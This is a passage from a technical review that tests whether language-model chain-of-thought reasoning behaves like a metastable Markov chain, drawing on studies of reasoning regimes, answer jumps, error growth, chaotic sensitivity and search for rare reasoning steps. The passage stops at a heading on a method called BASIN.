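In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted a first-order Markov chain to clusters of reasoning steps. They used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and split the answers at explicit markers such as "Step 1:". For each step, they computed a matrix from the hidden representations of its tokens, added it to the matrices of all earlier steps and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues of the sum. They then sorted the steps into five clusters, which they labelled with roles such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis".

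Adding a matrix of this kind can never lower an eigenvalue. The numbers describing a step therefore tend to grow as the answer gets longer, and the clusters may largely reflect how far along the answer is. The reported positions fit this explanation. In all nine combinations of model and dataset in the appendix, the latest cluster has an average position between 6.3 and 6.6.

Yu and colleagues checked the fitted chain by simulating new sequences from it. In seven of the nine combinations, the clusters appeared in the same average order as in the real answers. The timing was less accurate. The cluster that came last in the real answers had an average position of only 3.0 to 4.7 in the simulations. Yu and colleagues report no dwell times or exit rates, so the study shows a typical sequence of stages but no evidence that the model gets stuck in any of them.

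Hu and colleagues criticise this way of defining states because the groups change with the layer, the way the text is divided, the clustering algorithm and the stage of training. In a follow-up that illustrates the problem, some of the same researchers used the same kind of embedding but seven clusters instead of five (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *How Hard Does It Think?*). They also point out that clusters from different layers need not correspond, so the same label can refer to entirely different groups of steps.

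The criticism is sound, though predictive states have a similar problem. They depend on a tolerance, as the ring shows, and on which improbable moves the researcher ignores, though not on a layer or a clustering algorithm. Researchers can at least measure hidden representations in large models.

### How long the measured regimes last

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, reported persistence in reasoning models. They compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning, three of which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took a representation at the end of each sentence and fitted regimes that switch as a Markov chain. The table shows their averages over four sets of problems. If p is the probability of staying in the same regime for another sentence, the mean stay is 1/(1 − p) sentences.

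| Model | Probability of staying, base → reasoning | Mean stay in sentences, base → reasoning | Spectral gap, base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 3.3 → 5.6 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 4.5 → 4.3 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen/QwQ, 32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 3.8 → 4.8 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Two checks by Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the regimes are real. Persistence dropped sharply when they shuffled the order of the sentences. Their encoder learns to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could exaggerate persistence, but the difference between base and reasoning models remained when they trained it on pairs of sentences that were not neighbours.

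A stay of four to six sentences is still short compared with the hundreds of sentences a model can spend on one unproductive approach. The spectral gaps of 0.07 to 0.12 are also much larger than those of a strongly metastable chain, such as the ring at ε = 0.001, where the gap is about 0.0001.

The regimes also correspond to stages of reasoning, and the same few are used for a whole set of problems. Kim and colleagues' clusters are much narrower, and one might contain only the rearrangements of a single equation. A model can alternate between calculating and checking every few sentences while it works on the same equation for pages. The time a model spends in one of these regimes, whether short or long, therefore neither refutes nor confirms the theory.

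*Beyond Scalars* (2026) reports even shorter stays for three states called reflection, exploration and certainty. In correct reasoning, certainty continues to the next step with a probability of about 0.37, for a mean stay of 1.6 steps. Failed reasoning looks more like a slow exit, since the probability of moving to certainty from either of the other states is below 0.05 per step, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 in correct reasoning. In a Markov chain with these probabilities, a failing attempt would take more than 20 steps on average to reach certainty, and a successful one six to eight. But certainty is an attitude rather than a new idea, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer.

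Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the next regime depends on regimes before the current one. In a Markov chain, the two-step transition probabilities follow from the one-step probabilities. For reasoning models, the observed two-step probabilities matched this prediction better than those of randomly reordered sequences did. In most runs, a chain that uses only the current regime also scored better on a statistical criterion than one that uses the last two.

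This is the most direct evidence that a Markov chain can describe reasoning at some level, but the procedure that assigns sentences to regimes already assumes a Markov chain, which may favour this conclusion. A comparison over two steps would also hardly detect the effect of an approach that the model abandoned a hundred sentences earlier.

### One kernel for every step

Even with a good definition of a state, Kim and colleagues must assume that a single transition kernel applies to the whole chain of thought, with the same probabilities at step 10 and at step 10,000. A real model may behave differently while it sets up a problem than while it checks an answer. Including the step number in the state would allow for this, but then the process would never return to a state, just as when the state is the whole text.

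Wang and colleagues studied how much depends on this assumption in a related problem. A process takes T steps among k states, and each step has its own kernel. A learner sees example runs and estimates the most likely final state for each starting state by counting outcomes and choosing the most frequent. In direct inference, each example shows only the start and the end. With a chain of thought, it also shows every step in between.

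| What the examples show | Examples needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Start and end only | log(k/δ) / (μ_min Δ_Q²) |
| Every step, identical kernels | [1/(T π_min Δ_P² r) + 1/(T π_min² r²)] · log(k/δ) |
| Every step, differing kernels | log(Tk/δ) / (q_min Δ²) |

Here δ is the permitted chance of error. μ_min, π_min and q_min are lower bounds on how often any state occurs at the start, in the long run, and at any single step, respectively. Each Δ is a margin, the smallest difference in probability between the most likely outcome and any other. Δ_Q is the margin for the whole run, Δ_P for one step of the shared kernel, and Δ is the smallest margin over all the differing kernels. r is close to 1 when the runs are long and the chain mixes quickly.

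If the kernels are identical, a run of T steps provides T observations of the same table, so the number of examples needed falls roughly as 1/T. If they differ, each step provides one observation of its own table, and this saving disappears. Whether showing the steps still helps then depends largely on the margins, because the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. In a two-step example from Wang and colleagues, the margin is 0.2 for the weakest single step and 0.28 for the whole run, so by this factor alone showing the steps would require about twice as many examples. In another of their examples, the margins are 0.4 and 0.24, and showing the steps would require only about a third as many.

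Experiments with language models agreed with the main prediction. In one, Llama-3-8B answered questions such as "What is the third-largest city in the second-largest US state?" with up to ten worked examples in its context. Showing the intermediate step helped more when both rankings used the same criterion, population or area, than when one ranked by population and the other by area. These tasks have only two steps, so they test the effect of a shared kernel but not the behaviour of long chains.

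A shared kernel may be of little help in a metastable chain. This is an inference from the formula for r, which Wang and colleagues do not apply to that case:

r = 1 − χ₀ / (T π_min γ)

χ₀ measures how far the starting distribution is from the stationary one, and γ is the pseudo-spectral gap of the whole chain. Assumption 1 of Kim and colleagues requires a large gap inside each cluster, but rare exits make the gap of the whole chain very small. Unless T is larger than χ₀/(π_min γ), r is zero or negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

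In the ring at ε = 0.001, γ is about 0.0002 and π_min is about 1/40. If every example starts at a random state of cluster 1, χ₀ is about 1.7. If the unstated constant in the bound is 1, r is positive only for examples longer than about 350,000 steps, or almost nine laps of the ring. The ring has no single most likely next state, so the theorem on choosing one doesn't strictly apply. But the lemma behind the theorem includes the same condition, and it concerns only how often the examples visit each state.

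An example of 1,000 steps that starts in cluster 1 usually stays there throughout. It contains 1,000 observations of the shared kernel, but nearly all are of easy steps in one part of the graph.

Starting the examples at random points all around the ring would remove most of the difficulty, because χ₀ would be 0 and r would be 1. The visits would still be less even than in a fast-mixing chain, because the lemma has a second term that grows as γ shrinks. Kim and colleagues assume similarly favourable data for pretraining. Their base model learns from single steps whose starting states cover the whole graph, so its training data include every cluster without relying on a walk to reach it.

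## Phase transitions: what changes suddenly, and what has been measured

Kim and colleagues call the rare moves between clusters phase transitions. Other researchers use the term for three kinds of sudden change, and evidence for one kind is not evidence for another.

### Four meanings of the term

In the metastable theory, the sudden change is a rare escape within a single run, while the model and its settings stay the same. The escape happens when the model samples an unlikely step, and its timing varies between runs from the same starting point.

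In physics, a phase transition happens when a control such as temperature passes a critical value and the state the system settles into changes abruptly. At normal pressure, water settles as ice below 0 °C and as liquid above it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a sampling temperature at which the kind of text it typically produces suddenly changes.

Abrupt changes also happen during training, when a model acquires an ability within a short part of the run and can then use it in every later output. Finally, a generator may make a decisive change at a fixed moment of generation, which researchers call a critical window. For example, an image model might always determine what its picture shows about halfway from noise to finished image.

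Supercooled water shows why an escape from a metastable state is not a phase transition in the strict physical sense. Every bottle of pure water has the same freezing point, but a bottle kept at −5 °C freezes at a random moment, without any control parameter crossing a critical value.

The ring of clusters has no critical value either. Its mean dwell time is about 10/ε, which grows smoothly as ε shrinks. The long-run share of time spent in each cluster is the same for every positive ε. No finite Markov chain in which every state can reach every other has a sharp transition of this kind, because its long-run shares vary smoothly with its transition probabilities. In physics, sharp transitions occur only in the limit of infinitely many interacting parts.

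### What escape by chance predicts

In the ring at ε = 0.001, a run leaves its cluster with a probability of about 0.0001 per step. The chance that it is still there after t steps is almost exactly e^(−t/10,000), so the dwell times are nearly exponential. Half the runs leave within about 6,900 steps, but one in ten stays for more than 23,000. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so comparing the two is a convenient test. The dwell times are not exactly exponential because the first few steps in a cluster depend on where the run entered.

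A run's chance of leaving a cluster doesn't depend on how long it has been there, so sending a stuck run back to the point where it entered doesn't help.

A constant chance of escape is predicted only within one cluster of one problem, and pooling different problems can hide it. Suppose runs on half the problems escape with probability 0.001 per step and runs on the other half with probability 0.0001. The average chance of escape starts at 0.00055 per step, but after 3,000 steps most of the runs with the higher probability have left, and the average among the rest is 0.00016. The model would appear to get increasingly stuck, although no run's chance of escape has changed.

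Conversely, a histogram of total solution times can look far from exponential even if every dwell time is exponential. A run in the ring needs three exits to reach cluster 4, so it rarely arrives early, and the standard deviation of its arrival time is only 58% of the mean.

Each run enters cluster 4 in a single step, but the share of runs that have reached it rises smoothly, from 8% after 10,000 steps to 58% after 30,000 and 88% after 50,000.

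Raising the step limit also shouldn't lower the success rate, because any run that finds the answer within 10,000 steps has also found it within 20,000. This is true of any process that stops when it finds the answer, so a rising success rate is only weak support for metastability.

The stopping condition matters because a run that doesn't stop when it reaches the answer can move away from it again. If runs stay longer in a wrong cluster than in the right one, accuracy at a preset step can fall as that step is moved later. A fair test also has to extend the same runs, because comparing long traces with short ones mostly compares hard problems with easy ones.

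### Sudden jumps without metastability

A jump in one run can have much simpler causes. During a long multiplication, the probability that a model assigns to the correct product may stay low until the last addition and then rise sharply. The jump comes at the same line every time, and no rare step delays it.

Steady progress can also look like a jump when it is measured as a probability. Suppose the evidence for an answer, measured in log-odds, rises evenly from −50 to +50 over a run. The answer's probability then goes from 10% to 90% within about 4% of the run and hardly changes during the rest.

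A maze-solving model is a real example of a jump on a fixed schedule. In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained an image model with about 20 million parameters to turn a picture of a maze into the same picture with the solution marked in red. Generation runs from t = 0, the empty maze, to t = 1, the solved one. In 20 test mazes, Medeiros detected none of the solution up to t = 0.68, about a quarter of it at 0.70 and nearly all of it at 0.72. The solution began to appear at 0.70 in every maze, and all parts of the path appeared together.

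Medeiros calls this a phase transition and compares it to a moment of insight. The onset can't be an escape by chance. If it were an exponential waiting time with a mean of 0.70, each maze's onset would have only about a 1% chance of falling in the same 0.02-wide interval, but all 20 did.

The change may not be abrupt. Medeiros trained the model on straight-line blends of the two pictures, in which a path pixel fades evenly from white to red, so its green and blue components have fallen to 30% of full brightness at t = 0.70. A detector that counts a pixel as red from about that level would register a sudden onset at 0.70 in every maze. Medeiros also describes a faint pink tint along the whole path before t = 0.3, which suggests that the solution was forming long before it was detected.

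The same study shows a change during training, which happens on a different timescale. The model drew sharp walls after 10 passes through the training data but began to connect its paths only at around 25. Medeiros notes that the loss curve shows no dramatic break at that point.

### Jumps in the probability of the right answer

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut language models' reasoning traces at successive points, asked for the answer at each cut and recorded the probability of the correct one. They compared two 32-billion-parameter models, R1-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. The probability of the correct answer often rose suddenly when a model reached it.

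Hwang and colleagues' method makes jumps easy to find. They define the jump as the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeds the average of the previous four. Every trace therefore has a jump, even if it rises steadily, so the jump's size is more informative than its existence. For answers with several digits, they also multiply the probabilities of the digits, so if each of three digits goes from 20% to 90%, the product goes from under 1% to 73%.

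The word "wait" usually introduces a reconsideration before the jump and a check after it. On problems it solved, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many early "wait"s as R1-32B, but only 1.6% of them preceded a rise close to 100% within the next 384 tokens. An early "wait" in R1-32B was about four times as likely as one in s1.1-32B to precede a rise of more than 80%.

In metastable terms, each early "wait" could be an attempt to leave a cluster, and R1-32B's attempts succeed more often. But at the start of a new paragraph, R1-32B gave "wait" a higher average probability in traces that ended in a wrong answer (26%) than in those that ended in a right one (15%), probably because harder problems produce both more reconsidering and more errors.

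Hwang and colleagues also suppressed words typical of wrong traces, including "wait" and "alternatively". R1-32B's average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1-32B's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. These words therefore seem to help R1-32B. But the experiment suppressed several common words at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "wait".

Inserting extra "wait"s into a trace can improve answers. One proposed explanation is that a jump occurs once the number of "wait"s reaches an internal threshold, so each unsuccessful "wait" would bring the model closer to success. This conflicts with the metastable account, in which the tenth attempt to leave a cluster is no more likely to succeed than the first. Comparing success rates for the first, second and later "wait"s on the same problem would help decide between the two.

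### Early answers

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They report that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, changed its answer at least once in 32% of queries. This average includes tasks that involved choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, it changed in 80.6% of traces, or 76.5% after they filtered out changes that lasted only a few sentences.

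The numeric traces averaged 7.2 changes each before this filtering and 1.6 after it. A metastable process might produce this pattern of brief flips around one answer with an occasional lasting switch. However, a forced answer is only a rough guide to the thought state, because a model can try several methods while its best guess stays the same, or change its guess without changing its method.

Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer. Numeric traces with any lasting switches had about two of them. Two randomly placed switches would leave a third of the trace after the second, on average, but the measured share was 52%. Answers therefore settled earlier than a constant rate of switching would suggest, perhaps because models tend to check an answer for a while before they stop.

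### Early failures

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for where reasoning goes wrong. They split traces from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics into segments at blank lines. They used Gemini 3 Pro to label each segment as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of traces, only one segment was invalid, and the model then continued coherently from the mistake.

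This is consistent with a run entering a mistaken cluster and staying there. But failed traces went on much longer than successful ones, so the result doesn't show that early steps are especially dangerous. For example, a mistake at segment 20 would come halfway through a trace that ended at segment 40, but if the mistake stretches the trace to 100 segments, it falls in the first 20%.

A constant chance of failure at each step can produce the reported figure. If failures at that constant rate come, on average, 16% of the way through the full trace, about 85% of them will fall in the first 30%.

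Zhu and colleagues also went back to the last valid segment before each failure and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of cases, at least one reached the correct answer, so those failures were partly bad luck. Some of the remaining cases may be dead ends, but in others the sampling may have missed rare correct continuations. If 1% of continuations reach the correct answer, 20 samples have only an 18% chance of including one.

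### Loops and lost answers

Repetition loops are the clearest evidence that a run's history can matter. Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of numbers from loops of whole statements. Number loops are equally common in all types of model and usually arise when a task requires a very long output. Statement loops are much more common in reasoning models. They typically follow a surge of reflective sentences and a shift in the model's hidden representations, and Duan and colleagues used the shift to predict loops before they began. A run that shows these signs is more likely to get trapped than one that doesn't, even if both are working on the same idea.

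Pipis and colleagues found a related effect in transformers performing an artificial graph-navigation task. Even when no step was hard to learn, the models' errors were correlated over time, so they kept choosing the same few actions. With such correlated errors, successive attempts to leave a cluster would not be independent, and an exponential distribution would underestimate the longest waits.

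Some runs also find the right answer and then lose it. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that in over 67% of such cases the model explicitly reconsidered before it abandoned its approach. This is consistent with the metastable theory, in which a run can't recognise its target. Extra steps can therefore reduce the accuracy of the final answer, even though they can't reduce the chance that the right answer appears somewhere in the trace.

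Zhou and colleagues also found that abandonment increases with the number of tokens, but this may simply be because longer traces have more opportunities for it. Only a rising rate per token would be evidence against a constant chance of escape.

### Growing errors

A simple alternative explanation for failures in long reasoning is that mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error and the model never repairs one, it will complete 100 steps without a fatal error 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. This explanation doesn't depend on clusters, and some version of it must apply to any fallible reasoner that doesn't check its work.

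Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, add that later steps can amplify earlier errors. They derive a maximum useful number of steps:

N* ≈ (1/2λ) · ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

Here λ is the rate at which an error grows per step, σ² is the noise each step adds, and Ψ is the total error the reasoning can tolerate. With λ = 0.1, σ² = 0.01 and Ψ = 1, the limit is about 16 steps. Halving the noise raises it only to 19, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the noise. According to this formula, a somewhat less noisy model would gain very little.

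Li and colleagues found that on olympiad-level problems, chains of fewer than about 20 steps performed well, while longer ones had success rates below 10%. But harder problems need longer chains and failed attempts tend to run long, so almost any theory would predict that long chains do badly.

One proposed remedy has the model summarise its progress when an estimate of accumulated uncertainty gets too high, delete its earlier reasoning and continue from the summary. This is also a better test of whether a run is merely waiting for a rare step, because deleting the earlier reasoning shouldn't help if it is. In one comparison, the remedy raised the success rate of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 12.5% to 42.7%, but a method that only trains models to write shorter chains reached 40.2%. Another comparison on the same benchmark gives a similar Llama model a baseline of 76.8% and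 a gain of less than seven percentage points. The size of the benefit is therefore unclear.

In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different argument. The "decision advantage" is the probability of the correct conclusion, given the model's current state, minus the probability of its negation. Liao assumes that each step makes right and wrong lines of reasoning harder to tell apart, multiplying the difference between them by at most a constant η < 1. The advantage after L steps is then at most its initial value times η^L. With η = 0.99, an initial advantage of 0.9 falls to 0.1 or less after about 220 steps.

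The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption, which Liao states but doesn't derive. The assumption fails for a run that stops at its answer, because a finished right answer and a finished wrong one stay different. The curve also declines smoothly, so the critical length depends on where one sets the threshold for reliability.

Liao also tested periodic resets in a text-based navigation game with two language models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o. Agents with resets explored more rooms and went back and forth less. But these agents also skipped moves they had already made since the last reset, which reduces backtracking by design.

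Very long successful chains are hard to reconcile with a short fixed limit. The October 2026 results from OpenAI involved perhaps millions of tokens of reasoning each. Errors may still grow between corrections, but the models behind these results must either make very few errors or repair most of them.

### Chaotic sensitivity

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow into very different outcomes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for this in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran it at temperature zero and slightly disturbed the numerical representation of the prompt. In about 90% of pairs, the disturbed runs wrote identical text for a while. Then one token differed, and their texts quickly diverged.

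This result shows that sudden changes can occur without random sampling. Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back the model could attend, and found that its attention to earlier text carries the disturbance forward. With a medium-sized window, the runs never separated, because the disturbed prompt left the window while the texts were still identical. With a large window, the runs separated after a delay.

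Chaos and metastability are compatible. Jaca and colleagues themselves describe runs that stay in one region of meaning for a long time and then move abruptly to another. Many chaotic systems also have exponential escape times, so the exponential test can't distinguish between the two accounts.

The metastable and chaotic accounts differ in what causes the exit. In the metastable model, a random draw causes it, so at temperature zero the run would never take a step with a probability of 0.001. If a real model changes its approach at temperature zero, it must be because its growing text has changed the probabilities. Under the chaotic account, tiny changes to the prompt should make the times of these exits vary widely.

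The chaotic account also predicts that, if differences grow by a constant factor per step, a disturbance ten times smaller should delay the separation by a fixed number of steps. Jaca and colleagues found that such steady growth fitted their data poorly, because the separation came in jumps.

### Gradual discovery of clues

Reasoning might also consist of many small discoveries, with no single step holding everything up. Hao Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models it as the discovery of clues that make other clues easier to find. If m is the share of clues found so far, the model is

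dm/dt = (1 − m)[a + b·G(m)]

where a is the rate of chance discoveries, b is the strength of guidance from known clues, and G(m) increases with the share of clues found. Discovery can speed up as clues accumulate, and it slows down when few are left.

To measure this, Ai had a strong model answer 100 questions from each of four datasets, ten times each. A weaker model then predicted the text token by token, and a token counted as a clue if the weaker model gave it an unusually low probability. The rate of clues looked random in a single trace, but the rate averaged over half of a dataset's questions followed a curve that closely matched the one for the other half.

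The smooth averages don't favour this account over metastability, because metastable runs are also irregular individually and smooth on average. Ai stretched all traces to the same length before averaging, which removes the information about waiting times. The equation has several adjustable parameters but fits only the first half of the curves. A token that surprises a weaker model may reflect the stronger model's style instead of a useful discovery.

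The accounts differ in how much solution times should vary and in which hints should help. If a problem needs 100 clues in a row, and the wait for each is exponential with a mean of 100 steps, the total averages 10,000 steps with a standard deviation of only 1,000. A single rare exit from a cluster with the same mean has a standard deviation of 10,000. In Ai's model, almost any clue helps with the next ones. In a metastable process, a hint that supplies the missing link between clusters saves most of the wait, while hints from inside the current cluster are nearly useless.

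### Observations that separate the accounts

The most direct test would be to cut a trace where the model is circling, sample 200 continuations from that point, and record how long each takes to change its approach. Continuations that reach the length limit first must count as still waiting, because leaving them out would remove the longest waits. With 200 complete waits, the ratio of standard deviation to mean would have a sampling error of about 0.07 if the waits are exponential. That is small enough to distinguish a single exit (a ratio of 1) from three equal exits in a row (0.58) or 100 small steps (0.1).

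They would then take a continuation that is still circling after a long time and sample 200 more from that point. The average new wait should be the same as before if escape is memoryless, longer if repetition reinforces itself, and shorter if the text has accumulated useful information.

| Observation | Metastable escape | Growing errors | Chaos | Gradual clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of waits ÷ mean | About 1 | No clear prediction | Possibly also about 1 | Well below 1 |
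| Chance of progress after a long wait | Unchanged | Lower | No clear trend | Higher at first |
| Deleting the text written while stuck | No benefit on average | Benefit | Different timing, no clear benefit | Harm, if it removes clues |
| Allowing the same runs more steps | More runs reach the answer | Final accuracy falls past a limit | No clear prediction | More clues found |

None of the measurements described above tests whether the time to a change of approach is exponentially distributed. Hwang and colleagues locate jumps within traces, and Datta and colleagues count changes of answer. Zhu and colleagues come closest because they resample from a fixed point, but they record only whether a continuation succeeds. Recording the time to each change of approach would make their experiment such a test.

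## Search: finding the rare steps

The simplest remedy for a stuck model is to run it again. Whether that works depends on how many hard steps the problem needs. In the ring of clusters at ε = 0.001, a run leaves its cluster with probability 0.0001 per step. The number of exits in a run of n steps therefore follows, almost exactly, a Poisson distribution with mean m = n/10,000. The answer is three exits away, and the chance of at least three exits is

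1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2)

For a run of 1,000 steps, m is 0.1 and the chance of success is 0.0155%. Thirty such runs have about a 0.5% chance of including a success. A single run of 30,000 steps takes the same total number of steps, but its m is 3 and its chance of success is 58%.

Both methods produce three exits on average. With the short runs, those exits occur in different runs, so one run gets from cluster 1 to cluster 2, another does the same, and neither gets any further.

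| How 30,000 steps are divided | Chance if one exit is enough | Chance if three exits are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 30,000 | 95% | 58% |
| 3 runs of 10,000 | 95% | 22% |
| 10 runs of 3,000 | 95% | 3.5% |
| 30 runs of 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% |

When one exit is enough, splitting the steps among several runs doesn't lower the chance of success, because escape is memoryless. When more exits are needed, splitting does lower it, and the loss grows quickly with the number of exits. On a larger ring where the answer is ten exits away, one run of 100,000 steps succeeds 54% of the time, while the chance that at least one of a hundred runs of 1,000 steps succeeds is about 2.5 in a quadrillion.

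A tree search avoids the penalty by continuing from each exit that a run finds. Suppose thirty runs start together in cluster 1, and as soon as one of them reaches cluster 2, all thirty continue from there. The first exit now comes after about 333 steps per run instead of 10,000. Within 1,000 steps per run, the group makes three exits 58% of the time, the same chance as one run of 30,000 steps. The total number of steps is no smaller, but the wait is thirty times shorter because the runs happen in parallel. Unlike plain repeated sampling, the search must detect when a run has left its cluster.

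### One long run or many short ones

Although long runs are better when a problem needs several hard steps in a row, separate runs are better when mistakes are final. In the earlier example, where half the exits from each cluster are fatal errors, only one run in eight reaches cluster 4. A single run of 900,000 steps therefore has a 12.5% chance of success, while thirty runs of 30,000 steps have about a 98% chance of at least one success.

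In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that long runs have an advantage on the task of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. In one family of graphs, the route passes through d intersections. At each one, a short path and a path twice as long both lead to the next intersection, and the model can't tell them apart in advance. If the model can take only 1.25 times as many steps as the shortest route requires, it must pick the short path at three quarters or more of the intersections to reach the end. A model that picks at random succeeds in about 2% of runs with 20 intersections, and in about 3 of every 10 million with 100. The number of short runs needed for a majority vote to work therefore grows exponentially with d.

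The proof treats a chain of thought as a walk that can look up only the neighbours of points it has already seen, an assumption the paper supports with heuristic arguments. These graphs have no rare steps, since both paths are equally likely. But as in the ring, many things must go right within the same run. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested a distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on such graphs. In one range of budgets, a slightly shorter chain of thought required many more votes to reach the same accuracy.

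Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. *L1* (2025), which trained models to keep to a requested length, found that majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain at the same token count. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on tasks that require many simple steps in sequence. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel attempts did better on mathematics and code.

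These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "sequential" means different things. Gu and colleagues use it to mean making new attempts with the earlier answers in view. They considered three explanations for the poorer results: how parallel answers are combined, the longer context, and reduced exploration after seeing earlier answers. Their experiments gave evidence against the first two. If reduced exploration is the cause, earlier answers keep the language model in the same cluster, a memory effect that the metastable model leaves out.

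### How the sparse-edge search works

The search that Kim and colleagues propose repeats the following procedure, starting each round from a random thought state:

1. Run N walks of the base model in parallel from the starting state.
2. For the first T₀ steps, record the states each walk visits. The states that all the walks have visited form the map of the cluster.
3. Continue the walks. When one steps outside the map, record that step as a hard step and stop the walk.
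4. End the round when every walk has stopped or reached T_max steps.

The mapping time T₀ is of order M(log M)², which is long enough for each walk to visit every state in the cluster. The map includes only states that every walk visits, so a walk that leaves early doesn't add another cluster to it. T_max is of order M/ε, about one dwell time. The number of walks N is of order log K, and the number of rounds is of order K log K.

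With these settings, the search recovers exactly the set of hard steps, with a probability of failure that falls roughly as 1/K. Failure is rare for three reasons. First, the map is almost always right. Second, each walk has at least a fixed chance of taking any given link out of the cluster, so the chance that all N walks miss it shrinks quickly as N grows. Third, with about K log K random starting points, the search almost certainly starts in every cluster at least once.

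The theorem does not specify the constants, so this example uses 20 rounds of 4 walks on the ring, with 100 steps of mapping and a limit of 10,000 steps. After 100 steps, a walk that has stayed in its cluster has about a 0.02% chance of having missed a state. Each walk still in its cluster then has about a 63% chance of finding the exit before the limit. Over the whole search, the chance of recording all four links is about 98.5%.

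If a walk leaves its cluster during the mapping phase, it is already outside the map when recording begins, so the procedure as described records its next easy step as a hard one. The proof bounds the chance of missing a link but does not count these false entries. In the example, about 1% of walks leave that early, so with 80 walks, more than half of all searches would contain at least one false entry. The search can avoid this by dropping every walk that is outside the common map when mapping ends.

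### Using the recorded steps, and what they cost

The list of recorded steps can serve as a process reward model, which rates intermediate steps to guide generation. The scorer here is a lookup table, though process reward models are usually trained neural networks. When the chain is at a state with a recorded link, the scorer multiplies that link's probability by a fixed factor and slightly lowers the probabilities of the other steps to compensate. Kim and colleagues choose the factor that raises ε to the largest value their hitting-time theorem covers. The expected time to an answer then falls by the same factor.

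In the ring, a factor of 10 cuts the mean time for three exits from 30,000 steps to 3,000. The scorer has no effect at the other nine states of the cluster, so it doesn't help the chain reach the exit state.

False entries matter here too, because an ordinary step in the ring has a probability of about 0.1, and multiplying that by 10 would make the step certain. If the recorded step led from a state back to itself, the chain would never leave that state.

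Kim and colleagues give the length of the search as the number of rounds times T_max steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is KM/ε, the expected number of steps to solve a single task without guidance. Taken literally, that formula gives 40,000 steps in the ring. Guidance saves 27,000 steps per task, so the total saved passes 40,000 during the second task.

The concrete settings give a less favourable figure. Twenty rounds of up to 10,000 steps take up to 200,000 steps, and the steps saved on eight tasks offset that. This counts parallel walks only once, as the paper does, which is reasonable for measuring waiting time but not total computation. The 80 walks average about 6,300 steps each, or about 506,000 in total, and it takes 19 tasks to offset them. Even so, the search takes little computation compared with what it saves a model that will solve thousands of problems.

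But all those tasks must use the same links. In the theory, every task is a pair of states on one fixed graph, so a link found once can be reused in later tasks. Solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x for *a* is a link between particular expressions, and a lookup table containing it would be useless for the next equation. To help with other equations, the scorer would have to detect something more general, such as the idea of solving for a parameter instead of the unknown. The theorem doesn't cover this generalisation.

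### Is leaving a cluster progress?

Kim and colleagues compare their reward for rare exits to the curiosity bonuses that some reinforcement learning systems give for reaching unfamiliar states. Leaving a cluster is a good proxy for progress under their assumptions that every possible step is valid and that no cluster is much harder to reach than the others. A chain that keeps changing clusters will therefore soon reach the answer.

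In a real model, the search would also record misremembered theorems, arithmetic mistakes and changes of subject. The scorer multiplies every recorded link by the same factor, so it hardly changes where the chain goes. If a cluster has one link towards the answer and nine equally likely links to errors, the chain takes the right one 10% of the time, with or without the scorer.

Some evidence suggests that when models switch answers while reasoning, they do better than chance. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their hidden representations instead of in text. It counted a switch when one answer led for at least three consecutive steps, and a different one later did the same and became final. Switches occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually a wrong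 option worded much like the question. The model moved to the correct answer in 52% of switches and to a wrong one in the rest. A random move from a wrong answer to one of three others would be correct a third of the time. The higher accuracy doesn't prove that switching helped, since the questions that prompted a switch may have differed from the others.

Outcome rewards, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work, would help separate useful links from harmful ones. In the cluster with ten links, making only the right one ten times as likely would raise its share from 10% to 53%. However, the first successes would be hard to get. If a run must pass through three such clusters in a row and any wrong link is fatal, only one run in 1,000 reaches the answer, so an outcome reward would provide no useful information about most runs. The rarity reward provides a signal in every cluster, but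 that signal is much less reliable.

### Penalising familiar strategies: BASIN

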